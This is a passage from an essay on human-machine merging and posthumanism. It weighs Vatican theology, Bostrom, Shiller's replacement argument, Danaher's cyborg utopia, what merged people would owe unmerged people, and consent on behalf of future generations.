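Leo XIV approved the publication of a longer treatment, the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). The Commission, a group of theologians that works under the Vatican's doctrinal office, argues that people form their identity from what they are given, starting with their bodies, and from their relationships with others and with God. It regards dependence and vulnerability as part of every human life, and says disability can also be an opportunity for good and wisdom. It concludes that humanity needs a saving relationship with God, not an "evolutionary leap".

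Readers who don't believe in God have little reason to accept that the body is God's gift. They can still accept the point about dependence, since people often learn to trust one another by needing help, and beings who never needed anything might not. But the charge of contempt for the body is too broad. It fits uploading much better than it fits implants or life extension, because someone who wants an implant in order to walk again, or who hopes to live to 150 in good health, may value their body a great deal.

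The Church doesn't oppose every transformation of humanity. The Vatican supports genuine scientific progress, and Christians hope that God will raise them to a new life after death. The Commission accepts a "full surpassing" of humanity, provided this purifies and recreates the human rather than replacing it. The Church therefore disagrees with transhumanists partly about who should transform humanity.

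### Bostrom's defence of becoming posthuman

Bostrom answers several of these fears in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He distinguishes dignity as moral status, which entitles someone to respect, from dignity as a noble quality that people have to different degrees. He argues that posthumans could have both, and that respecting them need not take anything away from humans. Human nature already depends partly on technology and society, and a hunter-gatherer might consider people today posthuman.

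Critics had predicted that enhancement would produce two species, one of which would enslave or slaughter the other. Bostrom thinks a continuum of people enhanced to different degrees is more likely, and notes that societies already protect people of very different abilities under the same laws. This is convincing for drugs and modest implants but less so for uploads, since a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain and can copy itself would fall outside the human range.

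In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as healthy lifespan or intelligence, far beyond what any current human could reach without new technology. He argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be good for many people. Most people would welcome ten more healthy years, or a memory good enough to follow a difficult piece of music, and might then welcome another improvement.

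This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all posthuman lives, because it is hard to say at which welcome step a person loses something essential. It doesn't fully answer Agar, because a long series of welcome steps can still lead somewhere the person would have refused to go at the start. Bostrom also claims only that some posthuman lives could be good, so someone can agree with him and still oppose any particular plan for merging.

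### Successors who were never human

Bostrom wants existing people to have the chance to become posthuman. Others think a worthy successor need never have been human, much as Moravec thought of machines as humanity's children. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for preferring humans.

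The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that people have a strong reason to provide a much better world for future generations if doing so requires little sacrifice. Artificial beings might live much better lives than humans could, so he concludes that people should bring about their own extinction and leave the Earth's resources to such beings.

If Shiller is right, there is no need to merge, because a successor could do without a human brain. Musk and Altman reject this view, since both want people to be part of whatever comes next. They can reply that caring about future generations isn't only about how good the world is. Parents who want their children to flourish would not be satisfied if happier strangers took the children's place. Shiller can answer that future humans are strangers too, but many people still care that somebody will continue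 their families, languages and unfinished work.

The replacement argument also depends on whether the machines would be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a civilisation full of technological marvels but with nobody there to benefit, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. If the successors felt nothing, humanity would in effect have left nothing behind, even if their civilisation appeared to thrive. A gradual merger has the advantage of starting with people who are certainly conscious and could stop if something seemed wrong. However, their reports would not be conclusive, as Schneider's chip test shows.

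### The cyborg utopia

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher asks what people would do if machines did almost everything better. He welcomes the end of most paid work, but fears that automation will also sever the link between what people do and the good things that happen. If machines cure diseases and make discoveries, people may enjoy the results without having achieved anything themselves.

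Danaher says humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they came to dominate the planet by thinking and cooperating better than other animals. Machines could push them out of it. In what he calls the cyborg utopia, people stay in the niche by combining with machines. People could then keep making discoveries, preserve much of what they already value, and explore places too hostile for unaltered bodies, such as other planets.

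He still doubts that this would be much of a utopia. People who upgraded themselves to compete with machines might remain tied to the working life he wants them to escape. They would also depend heavily on the technology, which could change their values unpredictably. The technology may also take a long time to arrive. He prefers a "virtual utopia", where people leave the niche to machines and devote themselves to games and other pursuits whose goals they choose.

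Merging would also preserve achievement only if the person's contribution mattered. A mountaineer who uses oxygen has still climbed Everest. But if the machine part of a joined system did nearly all the thinking, the human part might deserve little more credit than someone flown to the summit by helicopter. Danaher's alternative has its own drawback, because someone who wants to cure malaria will not be satisfied with a game about curing it, however difficult the game is.

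### What merged people would owe everyone else

The sociologist James Hughes, an advocate of "democratic transhumanism", hopes that humans, posthumans and chimpanzees will share rights because they are all persons. According to Bronstein's review, Agar doubts this because humans deny apes any part in politics, and even animal-rights activists would put humans before animals in a lifeboat. Agar also fears that people who had greatly extended their lives would have a reason to experiment on those who had not. If only years of life mattered, saving someone with 1,000 years left would justify sacrificing up to 19 people with 50 years left each.

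But under ordinary morality, a hospital may not take an old woman's kidneys to save a student, even though the student has more years to lose. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that moral status has a threshold: anyone who can give reasons and respond to them has full rights, and being cleverer doesn't earn more. Unmerged people would still be above that threshold. This is a good account of what merged beings should do, but it can't guarantee that they would do it. They might set a higher threshold that excludes unmerged people, as humans set one that excludes apes.

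At a minimum, merged people would owe everyone else enough land and energy to live on, the freedom to have children, and the truth. The comfortable human zoo that Bernal imagined would not meet this standard, because its inhabitants don't know they are in one. Unmerged people would also need some say over decisions that affect them, perhaps through trusted representatives if those decisions became too complex to follow. They should also be able to merge later, on fair terms. Bronstein notes that the world's poor, many of whom can't get treatment for malaria, would not have the option to merge.

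Merged people would have moral claims of their own. Agar distinguishes racism, which harms people who exist, from what he calls "mere existential prejudice" against beings who are only hypothetical. On that reasoning, a society wrongs no one by deciding not to create posthumans, but once they exist, a frightened majority that attacked them would be guilty of the same kind of prejudice as racists.

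### Deciding for later generations

Adults may be able to consent to a merger for themselves, but not for their grandchildren. If Vinge was right that a brain needs to grow up with a deep connection to a machine for it to work well, the most completely merged people would be those who had no say in it.

Parents already make some decisions like this. Surgeons give cochlear implants to deaf babies, often at around a year old, because children who get them later find it harder to learn spoken language. Some Deaf people object that this draws children away from their own language and community. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", so parents should avoid closing off choices their children could later make for themselves. A child who grows up unmerged can usually merge as an adult, but one whose brain developed around a machine may never be able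 to separate from it. That is a good reason to wait, unless waiting would close off most of the child's choices.

The International Theological Commission asks who should have the authority to decide what is good for everyone and where humanity is heading. No existing institution has that authority over people not yet born, and refusing to merge would also impose conditions on them, including ageing and disease. The choice can stay open as long as a self-sustaining population of unmerged people exists. Its members could merge later, but a civilisation of uploads might be unable to bring *Homo sapiens* back. Even someone who expects merging to be a great improvement therefore has a reason to want humans to live alongside merged beings for a long time.

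Keeping the choice open may mean going slowly. An essay from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, estimates that the timescale of technological change is less than a millionth of the time ahead. A century's delay would hardly matter on that scale, but almost everyone alive today who hopes to escape ageing would die before it ended.
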